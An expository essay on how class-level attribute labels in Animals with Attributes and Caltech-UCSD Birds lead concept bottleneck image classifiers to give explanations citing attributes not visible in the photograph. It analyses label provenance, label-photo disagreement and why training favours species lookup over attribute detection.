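# Attribute labels that do not match the image, and explanations that cite absent attributes

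## Where the attribute labels come from and how classifiers explain with them

In computer vision, an attribute (many papers say "concept") is a nameable property of the thing in a picture, such as "striped" or "has hooves". Some image classifiers first estimate which attributes apply and then predict the species from those estimates, so that a person can read the attributes as the reasons for the answer. Training such a model requires photographs with attribute labels, and labelling thousands of photographs one by one is expensive. In some widely used datasets, somebody avoids this expense by writing one list of attributes per species and copying it to every photograph of that species.

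In Animals with Attributes, a 2009 collection of animal pictures, a photograph showing only a zebra's head and neck is labeled "hooves" and "tail" because zebras have both. A classifier trained on these labels can name the animal correctly and still give "hooves" as one of its reasons, although no hooves are visible. The model cannot have recognized the zebra by seeing its hooves, so the explanation misleads anyone who reads it to learn how the model reached its answer. The explanation is also less useful for catching mistakes. If the model mistook a tiger's striped flank for a zebra's, it could cite "hooves" in the same way, and a reader who saw only the flank could not check whether the animal had hooves. An absent attribute is one that a label or explanation gives as present but that nobody can see in the image, whether or not the species has it.

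### From a psychology experiment to Animals with Attributes

The animal labels come from psychology research and are almost two decades older than the dataset. In *Default Probability*, Osherson, Stern and colleagues (1991) studied how people assign probabilities when they have no frequencies or symmetry (like that of dice) to go on. Their model was based on similarity, which they took to depend on features, and they tested it against undergraduates' probability judgments about mammals. The model required each mammal's features as input, and human raters supplied them.

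Accounts of what the raters did differ a little. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare say that people rated whether each of 48 animals had each of 85 features. *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) describes a table of how strongly people associate the 85 attributes with the animals. Whether a zebra has hooves is a matter of fact, while how strongly someone associates timidity with elephants is a matter of opinion. In both accounts, people rated kinds of animal rather than individual photographs.

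Charles Kemp and colleagues reused the ratings in a 2006 paper on how a program can learn systems of concepts. Notes on their data at the University of Washington describe the ratings as "primarily" the work of Osherson's group. By then the table had 50 animals, so two had presumably been added to the original 48. The table is a good record of what people believe about species. In *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009) built a family tree of the 50 species from the table alone. The predictions of a model that used the tree correlated with people's judgements of arguments such as "cows and chimps need biotin, therefore horses do", with correlations from 0.85 to 0.96 over five sets of arguments.

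The ratings are numbers, but attribute classifiers usually train on yes-or-no labels, so someone has to choose a cut-off. The file that Kemp and colleagues used was already binary, judging by its name (50animalbindat). The notes on it don't give a cut-off for the animals, although they do for another dataset in the same bundle, on relations between nations, where the researchers split each continuous variable at its mean. Whatever the cut-off, a "yes" for zebras and hooves means only that the rating was high enough, and doesn't describe any particular zebra.

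Some attributes cannot be judged from any photograph. The MIT slides list 25 of the 85 attributes for the elephant. "Gray", "hairless", "tusks" and "tail" can be seen from the right angle. "Vegetation" and "grazer" need a picture of the animal eating, and "group" needs more than one elephant in the picture. On a strict sorting, seven of the 25 cannot be seen in any still photograph: "smelly", "slow", "strong", "inactive", "oldworld", "timid" and "smart". "Oldworld" is on this list because it describes where the species comes from, so it still applies to an elephant in an American zoo. A model that predicts "smelly" correctly must be using something else in the picture that goes with smelly animals, most obviously the species itself.

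Lampert and colleagues expressly allowed attributes that go beyond appearance, including geographic ones, because they wanted to use the table for zero-shot learning, which means recognising kinds of animal for which the computer has no training pictures. They collected photographs to match the table's 50 animals, 30,475 in total according to *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the download page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA).

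Their main method, direct attribute prediction, trains one classifier per attribute on the animals that do have training pictures. Given a photograph $x$ of an unfamiliar animal, each classifier produces a probability. In the notation of Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, the program then picks the class $c$ with the largest value of

$$\prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

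Here $M$ is the number of attributes, $a_m^c$ is the table's entry for attribute $m$ in class $c$, and the denominator corrects for how common that entry is among the training animals. The formula selects the animal whose attribute list best fits the attribute classifiers' outputs.

One list per class is right for this purpose, because the unfamiliar animal has no training photographs to label and the program has only the list to go on. A hidden hoof may do little damage, since it affects only a few of the 85 factors and the program outputs a name without reasons. Labelling by class also saves a lot of labour, as Xian and colleagues point out. The table has 4,250 entries, whereas marking every photograph for every attribute would have taken about 2.6 million judgements. The method works to a limited extent. On the newer version of the dataset, ISTA (2017) lists direct attribute prediction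 at 46.1 per cent correct on animals absent from training, and the best of the 13 methods compared at 63.8 per cent.

In a related method, indirect attribute prediction, an attribute score (a number expressing the model's confidence that an attribute is present) can be high even when the attribute isn't visible. The method first estimates the probability of each animal it was trained on, then computes the score for "hooves" by adding up the probabilities of all the animals whose attribute lists include hooves. If the model gives "zebra" a probability of 0.95, "hooves" scores at least 0.95, whether the photograph shows the whole zebra or only its head. This is a sensible intermediate step in predicting the class, but the score doesn't show whether hooves are visible in the photograph.

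The 2009 photographs had no public licence, so researchers could obtain only numerical features computed from them and could not run new neural networks on the images. To replace them, Xian and colleagues created Animals with Attributes 2, using 37,322 freely licensed images that they gathered in 2016 from Flickr and other public sources. They kept the same 50 classes, 85 attributes and class table, so the labels for the new images come from ratings that are mostly a quarter of a century older.

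A class-level attribute label is set once for a whole class and copied to every image in it, while an image-level label comes from someone who looked at that particular image. Papers do not always make clear which kind they mean. *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2013) describes "over 30,000 images of 50 animal classes, annotated with 85 semantic attributes", which could suggest that someone annotated each image, although the labels were set per class.

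### Caltech-UCSD Birds and the majority vote

Caltech-UCSD Birds, the other dataset on which much of this research depends, started out with image-level labels. Wah and colleagues released it in 2011 with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, a crowdworker answered yes or no for 312 attributes, such as wing colours and beak shapes, and recorded how certain the answers were. So in principle, the labels for a bird standing in grass could reflect that its feet are hidden.

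Most later work does not use those labels unchanged. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found them noisy. Each label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and many attributes are so similar that workers disagreed on, for example, whether a belly was red or rufous (a reddish brown). Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", every crow gets that label. They then dropped every attribute that held for fewer than 10 species after the vote, which cut the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

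The vote removes stray errors, but it also turns image-level labels back into class-level ones, which can add attributes that a photograph doesn't show and remove ones that it does. If workers marked a black beak in 70 per cent of a species' photographs and could not see the beak in the rest, all of the photographs are now labelled with a black beak. An attribute that shows in only 45 per cent of them is removed from all. Near-synonyms can also cancel each other out, so a species whose belly half the workers call red and half call rufous may end up with neither colour. Koh and colleagues call the shared list an approximation that is mostly true for this dataset, except for hidden parts and species in which the sexes or age groups look different. Others have since measured how far the lists depart from the photographs. Differences between the sexes cause worse errors than hidden parts do,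 because a zebra whose hooves are out of frame still has hooves, while a brown female labelled with the red breast of her species' males has no red breast at all.

The dataset records which attributes are visible in each photograph. Koh and colleagues did not use this information in training, where it could have helped, but they did use it in test-time experiments that simulated a person correcting the model. In those experiments, they set an attribute to 0 if it was out of view.

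The same paper contains a medical task with image-level labels. Radiologists graded individual knee x-rays for bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and other features, and two knees with the same overall grade of arthritis can have different labels. Even so, some labels come from the patient's group. In the study that supplied the x-rays, radiologists assessed most of these features only for participants who had reached the usual threshold for arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers entered zeros for all other participants, assuming the features were absent.

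### How a concept bottleneck model arrives at its reasons

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts attribute scores and then predicts the class from those scores. The two-stage animal recognisers of 2009 already worked this way. Koh and colleagues named the design and gave a simple method for building it with modern networks. They resize one layer of an ordinary image classifier so that it has one unit per attribute, and add a penalty during training that pulls each unit towards its attribute's label.

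For the birds, the computation goes as follows.

1. The photograph enters a neural network (Inception-v3, which had already learned from the general photo collection ImageNet), and the network outputs 112 attribute scores.
2. A squashing function can turn each score into a probability between 0 and 1.
3. A single linear layer holds one weight for every pair of species and attribute. For each of the 200 species it multiplies every attribute score by its weight and adds up the products.
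4. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

The photograph can affect the choice of species only through the 112 scores, which are the "bottleneck" in the model's name.

Koh and colleagues trained the two halves in three ways. In the joint version, both halves learn at once, and training minimises the class error plus $\lambda$ times the attribute error, where $\lambda$ sets how much the attributes count (0.01 for the birds). In the sequential version, the network learns the attributes first, and the linear layer then learns from the network's scores. In the independent version, the linear layer learns directly from the attribute labels. If those labels are class-level, all photographs of a species share one list, so the linear layer sees at most 200 different inputs in training, and its weights do not depend on what any single photograph shows.

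CBMs are usually judged by class accuracy, which is how often the model predicts the right class, and attribute accuracy, which is how often its attribute predictions match the labels. On the bird data, the joint model reached a class accuracy of 80.1 per cent and the other two versions about 76 per cent, against 82.5 per cent for an ordinary network with a layer of the same size and no attribute training. Attribute accuracy was about 97 per cent for all three CBMs, but only about one label in ten is a "yes", so a model that always predicted "no" would already score about 90 per cent. The CBMs did clearly better than that, with an average F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "no" answers, of 0.92. However, the labels they match are mostly a single list per species. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a validation set can be skewed so that a model with spurious correlations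 still gets high attribute accuracy. Class-level labels come close to this kind of skew, because when accuracy is measured against them, "hooves" is the correct answer for a picture of a zebra's head.

The explanation comes out of the linear layer. Write $s_j$ for the score of attribute $j$, $w_{yj}$ for its weight in class $y$ and $b_y$ for a constant. The total for the class is then

$$z_y = b_y + \sum_j w_{yj}\, s_j$$

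Each attribute contributes exactly one term, $w_{yj}\, s_j$, its class weight times its attribute score. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest gives a ranking of reasons, and an explanation usually shows the top few. Here is how that might go for the head-and-neck zebra, with invented numbers and scores in the form of probabilities:

| Attribute | Weight for "zebra" | Attribute score | Weight × score | Visible in the photograph? |
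|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 2.0 | 0.98 | 1.96 | yes |
| hooves | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.43 | no |
| tail | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | no |
| white | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.49 | yes |
| tusks | −1.8 | 0.02 | −0.04 | no |

The top three reasons are stripes, hooves and tail, but two of these attributes are absent from the image. The ranking is correct, since those are the three largest terms.

Such rankings need careful reading even when the scores are accurate. In the sequential and joint models of Koh and colleagues, the linear layer receives raw scores, which can be negative, and a negative score times a negative weight gives a positive term. "Tusks" can then rank high as a reason for "zebra" because the model found no tusks, and an explanation that prints only the attribute's name would mislead. A large term also may not distinguish between the likely candidates. If "hooves" has the same weight for horses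 as for zebras, it raises both totals equally and does not affect the choice between them.

### What "has hooves" can mean

When an explanation gives "has hooves" as a reason, a reader can take it to mean that zebras have hooves, that hooves are visible in this photograph, or that the model used its hooves score to predict "zebra". The reader can check the first claim in a zoology book, the second by looking at the photograph, and the third by inspecting the model's scores and weights. For the head-and-neck picture, the first and third claims are true and the second is false.

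An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model used, whether or not it is true of the image. The ranking from a CBM is faithful almost by construction, because the terms it lists are the ones that add up to the total, and this is much of the design's appeal. Koh and colleagues also want a doctor to be able to ask whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not found a bone spur. The doctor can always lower the number in the "bone spur" unit and see what happens to the prediction, but learns something about bone spurs only if that unit responds to them.

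An attribute score is grounded if it is driven by the visible evidence that a person would use for that attribute. A high hooves score on a photograph of only the zebra's head cannot be grounded, because the hooves are out of the frame. A score can also be ungrounded when the attribute is visible. Suppose the photograph shows the whole zebra, hooves included, but the hooves score is high because the network responds to the stripes. Every claim in the explanation is still true, since the species has hooves, they are visible and the model used the score. Revealing the problem would take a different picture, such as one of the same zebra in long grass that hides the hooves but not the stripes.

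When a network relies on stripes but its explanation says "hooves", whether the explanation is faithful depends on what "hooves" refers to. The explanation is accurate if the word names a unit in the network, but false if it means actual hooves. Explanations usually print the unit's name as though it were an ordinary English word, which confuses the two meanings. It is clearer to use "faithful" only for whether the explanation matches the network's arithmetic, and to ask separately whether the score is grounded.

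Zebras have hooves, so the label "hooves" is correct for the class even when a photograph doesn't show them, and zero-shot learning needed only class-level labels. But a label that is correct for the class doesn't justify an explanation that cites a red breast for a brown female bird. Nor does it justify a score for "smelly", which cannot be grounded in any picture because a photograph contains no evidence that a person would use to judge smell.

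## How far the labels disagree with the photographs

Crowdworkers labelled each photograph in the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) data. Koh and colleagues later replaced those labels with one list per species, so the lists can be checked against the original labels for each photograph. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the two sets for the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues kept, and found that they agree in about 82 per cent of cases. The other 18 per cent have several causes, and absent attributes like the zebra's hooves account for less than half of them.

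### Counting the disagreements

Each case is a pair of one photograph and one attribute, and there are about 1.3 million such pairs. For photograph $i$ and attribute $j$, let $u_{ij}$ be the worker's label and $v_{ij}$ the label that the photograph inherits from its species, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The workers also recorded a certainty $\kappa_{ij}$ from 1 to 4, where 1 means that the part was not visible and 4 means "definitely". For a certainty threshold $t$, the measure is

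$$\text{Agreement}(t) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \kappa_{ij} \ge t \text{ and } u_{ij} = v_{ij}}{\text{number of pairs with } \kappa_{ij} \ge t}$$

The workers and the species list agree on about 82 per cent of all pairs ($t = 1$). In an average photograph, they disagree on about 20 of the 112 attributes. Counting only the "definitely" answers ($t = 4$) keeps about 55 per cent of the pairs and raises agreement to about 84 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues conclude from this small gain that hesitant workers are not the main cause of the disagreement.

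The percentage overstates how similar the two sets are. Both consist mainly of "no" entries, so they would agree on many pairs even if their "yes" entries rarely matched.

In 64 to 65 per cent of the disagreements, the worker saw the attribute but the species list has "no". In the other 35 or 36 per cent, the absent-attribute cases, the list has "yes" but the worker did not mark the attribute. Absent-attribute cases make up roughly 6 per cent of all pairs, and the opposite cases nearly 12 per cent. For an average photograph, the list includes about 7 attributes that the worker did not confirm and omits about 13 that the worker saw.

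The figure of six in 100 understates the problem for explanations, which mostly cite attributes labelled "yes". The fraction of "yes" labels that the worker did not confirm is more useful, but calculating it requires the share of "yes" among all the class-level labels. Koh and colleagues' figure of about one in ten is an average of the attributes' separate ratios. Rare attributes weigh heavily in such an average, so the overall share can be well above one in ten.

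The voting rule sets a lower limit on the share of labels that are "yes". Each "yes" needed a majority, so fewer than half of the "yes" labels can be unconfirmed. For 6 in 100 pairs to be unconfirmed, at least 13 in 100 labels must be "yes". The 112 attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and bill shape, which gives a rough upper figure. If each species had one "yes" per group, a quarter of the labels would be "yes", and workers would have failed to confirm about a quarter of those.

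So probably between a quarter and a half of the "yes" labels are unconfirmed. Both figures are estimates, because a species can have two wing colours that won the vote, or none. If the vote skipped photographs in which the part was hidden, instead of counting them as "no", the fraction could be more than half.

### Hidden parts, varied plumage and mistaken workers

Saralajew and colleagues name three causes of disagreement, one of which is that the part is out of view because of the bird's pose, an obstruction or low resolution. A photograph can be labelled with its species' leg colour even when no leg is visible. Workers most often reported wing and tail details as not visible. Agreement is lowest for such attributes and higher for overall colour and size, which are visible in most pictures.

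The worker's "no" for a hidden part is not evidence that the bird lacks the attribute. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the example of a black tern whose wing is black but out of sight.

Visibility seems to cause less of the noise than Saralajew and colleagues claim when they call it a primary driver. Workers gave hidden parts a certainty of 1, so keeping only the "definitely" answers removes every pair that a worker reported as hidden, yet agreement rises by only two points. Among the remaining pairs, nearly 6 in 100 are "yes" on the list and "no" from a worker who was sure of the answer. These pairs make up about half of all the unconfirmed "yes" labels. Hidden parts can explain at most the other half, or just over 3 in 100 of all pairs.

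Another cause is that the vote erases variation within a species. Most photographs of black terns show black underparts and a minority show white ones, but the vote labels them all black. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure* examined how this error affects trained models. For the white-bellied birds, a model tended to get the species right when it wrongly predicted black underparts, and predicting white could lead it to the wrong species. A person who corrected the attribute to match the picture could therefore make the species prediction worse.

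Each white-bellied tern adds one disagreement in each direction, because the list includes a black belly that the picture lacks and omits the white one that the picture shows. Swaps like this can't explain why so many more of the disagreements are attributes that workers saw and the list omits. That imbalance requires cases in which no option won a majority. When the workers split between "red" and "rufous" and the list ends up with neither, every photograph of the species has a colour that the list omits. This happens whether the birds differ or the workers only choose different words.

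The remaining cause is plain error. Saralajew and colleagues show a picture of only a bird's head for which the worker marked attributes of the body and tail. Since most attributes don't apply to a given bird, such mistakes mostly add attributes that a worker marked as seen but that aren't on the list.

A later re-labelling suggests how such errors arise. For *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), researchers paid 89 people to label two bird photographs each for all 28 attribute groups, giving probabilities instead of yes or no. Most participants' probabilities were reasonably accurate, but a few were far off. Participants rarely chose the obscure colour "buff" even where it was right, and at least one was overconfident about the shape of a partly hidden wing. The researchers favoured photographs that models had misclassified, so these may have been harder than average. They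 measured accuracy against the original workers' labels averaged over each species, which they judged much less noisy than the new labels but "not definitive ground truth".

### What a 95 per cent match implies

Models trained on the species lists match them far more often than the workers do. In the audit, a concept bottleneck model had an attribute accuracy of 94.8 per cent, measured against the lists. A concept embedding model, a variant that gives the class predictor a vector for each attribute instead of only a score, had 94.9 per cent.

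Saralajew and colleagues argue that accuracy this high is a warning sign. A model that predicted exactly the attributes visible in each photograph would give the same labels as the workers, and so would match the species lists on only about 82 per cent of pairs. A model that matches them on 95 per cent must therefore be predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture, which it can only do by picking up cues to the species.

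The argument is open to objection because it treats the workers' labels as a record of what the photographs show. Suppose a species has plain black wings, fully visible in all 60 of its photographs, and workers pick the wrong colour for 10 of them. The vote still gives "black wings", so the workers agree with the list on 83 per cent of the photographs. A careful observer would agree with it on all of them, even without knowing the species. Some of the 18 per cent disagreement must be error that the vote has removed, so a careful observer could score above 82 per cent.

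How far above depends on how often the workers were wrong. Let $e$ be their error rate, and let $q$ be the share of pairs on which a careful observer would agree with the list. If errors are equally likely on every pair, the workers' agreement with the list is

$$0.82 = q(1-e) + (1-q)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{0.82 - e}{1 - 2e}$$

The second term is there because a worker who errs on a pair where the list is also wrong ends up agreeing with the list. The formula gives these values:

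| Workers' error rate | Careful observer's agreement with the species list |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 14.5% | 95% |
| 18% | 100% |

If the workers were wrong about one time in seven, a model could match the lists on 95 per cent of pairs by looking carefully at the birds. That error rate is high, but not absurd for amateurs choosing between red and rufous. However, this estimate favours the objection because it assumes that errors are evenly spread. If most workers call a buff breast white, the vote keeps the mistake and a careful observer disagrees with the list. Voting also doesn't help when a part of the bird, such as a leg, is hidden in the photograph.

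If fewer than 18 per cent of the class-level labels are "yes", which the limits worked out above allow, a model would score above 82 per cent by answering "no" for every attribute, without using the photograph. So 82 per cent can't be a strict upper limit for models that ignore the species.

The audit's appendix has results that bear on the objection, but they are hard to interpret. Saralajew and colleagues trained the same two kinds of model on the workers' labels and then scored them against the species lists. Both models matched the lists on 84.1 per cent of pairs and the workers' labels on only about 80 per cent. This would happen if training on many photographs averaged out the workers' mistakes, as the vote does. But both models were also learning to name the species, so species cues could have raised their agreement with the lists. The lists also contain fewer "yes" entries than the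 workers' labels (about 5 fewer per 100 pairs, judging by the direction of the disagreements), which favours any model that tends to answer "no". A more restricted model, which saw only small patches of the image and was not trained on species names, matched the lists on 77.7 per cent of pairs and the workers' labels on 74.8 per cent.

The opposite comparison is stronger evidence against the idea that the models detect what each photograph shows. The models trained on the species lists matched the workers' labels on about 81 per cent of pairs, compared with 82 per cent for the lists themselves. These models depart from the list on about 5 pairs in 100. If the workers had agreed with the model in half of those departures, the model would have matched the workers as often as the list does. It falls about a point short, so they agreed with it in only about four out of ten. If the models departed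 from the list because the picture showed something else, the workers should have agreed with them more often than not. Most of the departures therefore look like mistakes rather than correct detections of an unusual bird. This arithmetic rests on rounded figures, however, and covers only the few pairs where model and list differ.

The inference is safe for one kind of pair, where the body part is hidden and the model still gives its attribute a high score. If the legs are out of the frame, for example, the evidence for a high score on leg colour must come from somewhere else in the picture. The overall accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. Hidden parts account for at most just over 3 in 100 pairs, and a model with 95 per cent accuracy is wrong on 5 in 100, so in principle it could answer "no" for every hidden part and still be that accurate. At the 97 per cent that Koh and colleagues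 reported, there is little or no room for so many errors, unless hidden parts account for fewer pairs than this maximum.

A high match with the species lists is therefore grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a model reads species cues. There is good reason to think such cues are available. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports that a network trained to predict the 112 attributes and then the species learned the species much better, on average, than the attributes. If a network can recognise a species more reliably than a wing colour, it could easily infer the wing colour's label from the species. To find out whether a model does this, one has to examine the hidden parts separately or change the picture.

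### Why Animals with Attributes has no comparable figure

The same calculation is impossible for Animals with Attributes 2, because it has no image-level labels to compare with the class table. Researchers still train on the table. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the dataset with one shared attribute list per animal, both in full and in a version reduced from 85 attributes to nine. The nine include "fierce" and "solitary", which, like "timid", are hard to judge from a photograph.

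The 82 per cent figure for birds can't be used in place of the missing figure for animals. The bird lists come from a vote over the photographs themselves, so an attribute needs wide support in the pictures to be listed. The animal table comes from people's ratings of species, made without these photographs, so an attribute marked "yes" may be invisible in most or all pictures of an animal. The animal labels probably fit their photographs worse than the bird labels do, but this is a guess based on how the labels were made.

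Experiments with added label noise assume the existing labels are correct and measure how much further errors lower accuracy. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that adding 30 per cent noise lowered class accuracy by 9.4 per cent on Animals with Attributes 2 and by 51 per cent on the birds. These results also don't show how many of the original labels were already wrong for their photographs.

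The nearest substitute is a filter from *VL-Taboo* (Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues, 2022), which tests how vision-language models use attributes. These models score how well a text fits an image. The test needed attributes that were true of individual photographs, and the paper notes that the class table was unsuitable because it lists black, white, brown and grey for rabbits, although a typical rabbit has one or two of these colours.

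They therefore used the models themselves to choose which attributes to keep for each photograph. For each attribute on an animal's list, they wrote three short phrases, such as "a photo of a [attribute] animal", and averaged the model's numerical representations of them. They kept the attribute if the cosine similarity between this average and the representation of the photograph was above a cut-off. The cut-offs were 0.2 for OpenCLIP, 0.24 for CLIP and 0.245 for FLAVA, the three models they tested. The filter reduced the average number of attributes per animal by about a third, from 30.99 to 19.67, 20.61 and 20.10 respectively.

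Vogel and colleagues set each cut-off so that about 20 attributes would remain, so the share the filter discarded is not evidence that a third of the labels are wrong for their photographs. If they had aimed for 25, the filter would have discarded about a fifth. The similarity score has no threshold below which an attribute stops being visible, and nobody judged the pictures to choose the cut-offs. For about one photograph in a hundred, the filter removed every attribute, and it is hard to believe that a picture of an animal shows none of them.

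The similarity scores may also depend on the species. In another test, Vogel and colleagues had the models choose between two descriptions of a photograph, one with the right animal and wrong attributes, the other with the wrong animal and attributes that had passed the filter. The models chose the right animal for 92 to 99 per cent of the animal photographs. If the name of the animal matters this much, a phrase about hooves might score well against a picture of a zebra's head because zebras have hooves, and the filter would then keep a label it should remove. The filter also only removes attributes from the class list, so it can't find those that a photograph shows but the list lacks. These missing attributes were the larger part of the disagreement in the birds.

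## Why class-level labels teach a model to report unseen attributes

When every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, a model that recognises the species can predict all of them. A short calculation shows that no other method can produce better attribute scores, at least under the loss function that attribute classifiers usually minimise.

### The best score is a table lookup

Let $y$ be the class of an image $x$, and let $M_{jy}$ be the class table's entry for attribute $j$, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Under class-level labelling, the training label for attribute $j$ is $M_{jy}$ whatever the image shows. The model outputs a score $s_j$ between 0 and 1. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log s_j$ if the label is 1 and $-\log(1-s_j)$ if it is 0, so the loss is large when $s_j$ is close to the opposite of the label.

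A photograph can leave some doubt about the species. Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that an image with the appearance of $x$ belongs to class $y$. The probability that its label for attribute $j$ is 1 is then

$$p_j(x) = \sum_y M_{jy}\, P(y \mid x)$$

and the expected loss is $-p_j \log s_j - (1-p_j)\log(1-s_j)$. Its derivative with respect to $s_j$ is zero when

$$-\frac{p_j}{s_j} + \frac{1-p_j}{1-s_j} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_j = p_j(x) = \sum_y M_{jy}\, P(y \mid x)$$

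The best score for "hooves" is therefore the total probability of all the species whose attribute lists include hooves. A model can compute this score from a species recogniser and the class table, without checking whether a hoof is visible in the image.

Indirect attribute prediction uses this formula by design. The calculation above shows that a classifier trained directly on the photographs, with no lookup built in, has the same optimum if its labels come from the table.

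A photograph of a zebra's head might support a probability of 0.97 for zebra and 0.03 for horse. These probabilities are invented, but the entries for the two animals come from the Animals with Attributes table.

| Attribute | Zebra | Horse | Best score | Visible in the photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | yes |
| hooves | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | no |
| tail | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | no |

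The two attributes outside the frame get higher scores than the visible stripes. The only uncertainty is whether the animal is a zebra or a horse. Both have hooves and tails, so the uncertainty lowers only the score for stripes. If the photograph were so blurred that zebra and horse were equally likely, the score for "stripes" would drop to 0.50 and "hooves" would stay at 1.00.

With the invented "zebra" weights from earlier (2.0 for stripes, 1.5 for hooves and 0.8 for tail), the ranking terms are 1.94, 1.50 and 0.80. The explanation is again "stripes, hooves, tail", this time with the best scores that the labels allow.

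The formula can also give a low score to a visible attribute. If a black tern has a white belly but its species is recognisable, the formula should score black underparts near 1 and white underparts near 0.

### High accuracy without looking, and why rounding fails

Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model which identifies the species correctly can reach 100 per cent attribute accuracy on the bird lists by using the species as a key to the table. The recogniser doesn't have to be perfect for the figure to be high. Suppose it names the right species for 80 per cent of photographs, and that the wrong species it picks for the others share 85 per cent of their entries with the right ones. Its attribute accuracy is then

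$$0.80 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 0.85 = 0.97$$

Koh and colleagues' joint model had about these class and attribute accuracies. A model could therefore get such results without detecting a single attribute, though the 85 per cent is an assumption and the match doesn't prove that their model worked by lookup.

One proposed safeguard is to round every score to 0 or 1 before predicting the class. The decimals can carry information that the attribute's name doesn't express. In the zebra example, a stripes score of 0.97 also reveals the 3 per cent chance that the animal is a horse. Rounding removes this extra information, but all three scores round to 1, so the explanation still cites hooves.

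Rounding the scores doesn't stop the class predictor from identifying the species either. Each of the 200 bird species has its own list, so a correct list of zeros and ones identifies the species. Eight yes-or-no attributes can in principle distinguish 256 species, and the bird lists have 112 attributes. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of a CBM trained on these lists, a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the species from the scores fell by less than one percentage point.

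### Why a network might still learn to detect hooves

Networks that work quite differently inside can produce the ideal outputs the derivation describes. On a photograph of a whole zebra, a hoof detector and a table lookup both give "hooves" a score near 1. Their scores differ only when the hooves are hidden or the animal is unusual for its species. A real network, trained on limited data, may well combine the two methods, detecting parts that are easy to find and relying on species cues for the rest. But when the methods give different scores for a recognisable animal of a familiar species, the label matches the lookup, so further training moves the network's score toward the lookup's.

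The advantage can reverse with unfamiliar species. If a network has trained on zebras and lions but never on tigers, its species recogniser might score a tiger 0.6 for zebra, because of the stripes, and 0.4 for lion. A lookup then gives "hooves" a score of 0.6, whereas a detector that uses the feet in the image gives it a low score because the tiger has paws. Lampert and colleagues used the attribute table for zero-shot learning, which requires attribute classifiers that still work when stripes and paws appear together for the first time.

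There is some evidence that attribute classifiers learn more than to recognise the training species and look up its attributes in the table. *Improving Semantic Embedding Consistency by Metric Learning for Zero-Shot Classification* (2016) reports that Lampert and colleagues found direct attribute prediction much better than indirect attribute prediction. If the direct classifiers had learned only the lookup, the two methods should have performed about equally well. But the direct classifiers may have learned cues other than parts, since "stripes" can transfer to a new animal as a texture and "water" as a blue background. The two methods also train different classifiers, so the gap may only mean that one set gives better probabilities.

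Success on unfamiliar animals is, by itself, weaker evidence that a model detects attributes in the image. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022) reports that direct attribute prediction correctly classified 40.44 per cent of the test images from Animals with Attributes 2, although its detectors had learned from class-level lists. Guessing among the ten test animals of the standard split would be right about 10 per cent of the time. But a model that recognizes familiar animals and looks up their attributes can also beat guessing, because a new animal often resembles familiar ones with similar lists.

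The training loss also has no term for success on new animals. The zero-shot argument gives researchers a reason to want part detectors, but training pushes the network to learn them only if detecting shared parts is an easier way to fit the familiar species than recognising each one separately.

### Inferring one attribute from others

A model can also predict an unseen attribute from other attributes, without first identifying the species. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define an attribute's local region as a smallest set of input features, such as pixels, that fully predicts the attribute. For tail colour, this region would be the tail. They argue that an attribute's score should depend only on its local region, a property they call respecting locality.

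This definition captures what Raman and colleagues intend only if an attribute's value describes what is visible in the picture, which a class-level label may not do. In the photograph of the zebra's head, the label for "hooves" is "yes", and the stripes on the face predict that label perfectly. Under a literal reading of the definition, those stripes are therefore the local region for "hooves".

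Their theorem concerns a model that knows some attributes perfectly and has to predict another, $j$, without looking for it. The model has $s$ clues of the form "if known attribute $i$ has value $r$, then $j$ has value $q$". Whenever a clue applies, it is right with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and each clue applies to at least a fraction $\beta$ of the images. The theorem states that some predictor using only the known attributes has an error rate of at most

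$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The proof constructs this predictor, which goes through the clues in order, follows the first one that applies, and answers "no" if none does. The first term limits the errors from following a bad clue, and the second is meant to limit the chance that no clue applies. With ten clues that are each 95 per cent reliable and apply to 30 per cent of images, the bound is $0.05 + 0.7^{10}$, or about 8 per cent. A model could then be right about tail colour on 92 per cent of images without examining a tail.

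The proof has a gap, because it multiplies probabilities as if the known attributes were independent. Suppose the three known attributes are red breast, red belly and red underparts, that they always occur together, and that half the birds have them. Every bird that has them also has a red throat, and so do half of the others. By the theorem, the error for "red throat" should be at most $0.5^3$, or 12.5 per cent. But the model can only guess for the half of the birds without the three attributes, so its overall error is at least 25 per cent. A bound that holds without independence is $s\alpha$ plus the actual probability that no clue applies, which is much weaker when there are many imperfect clues.

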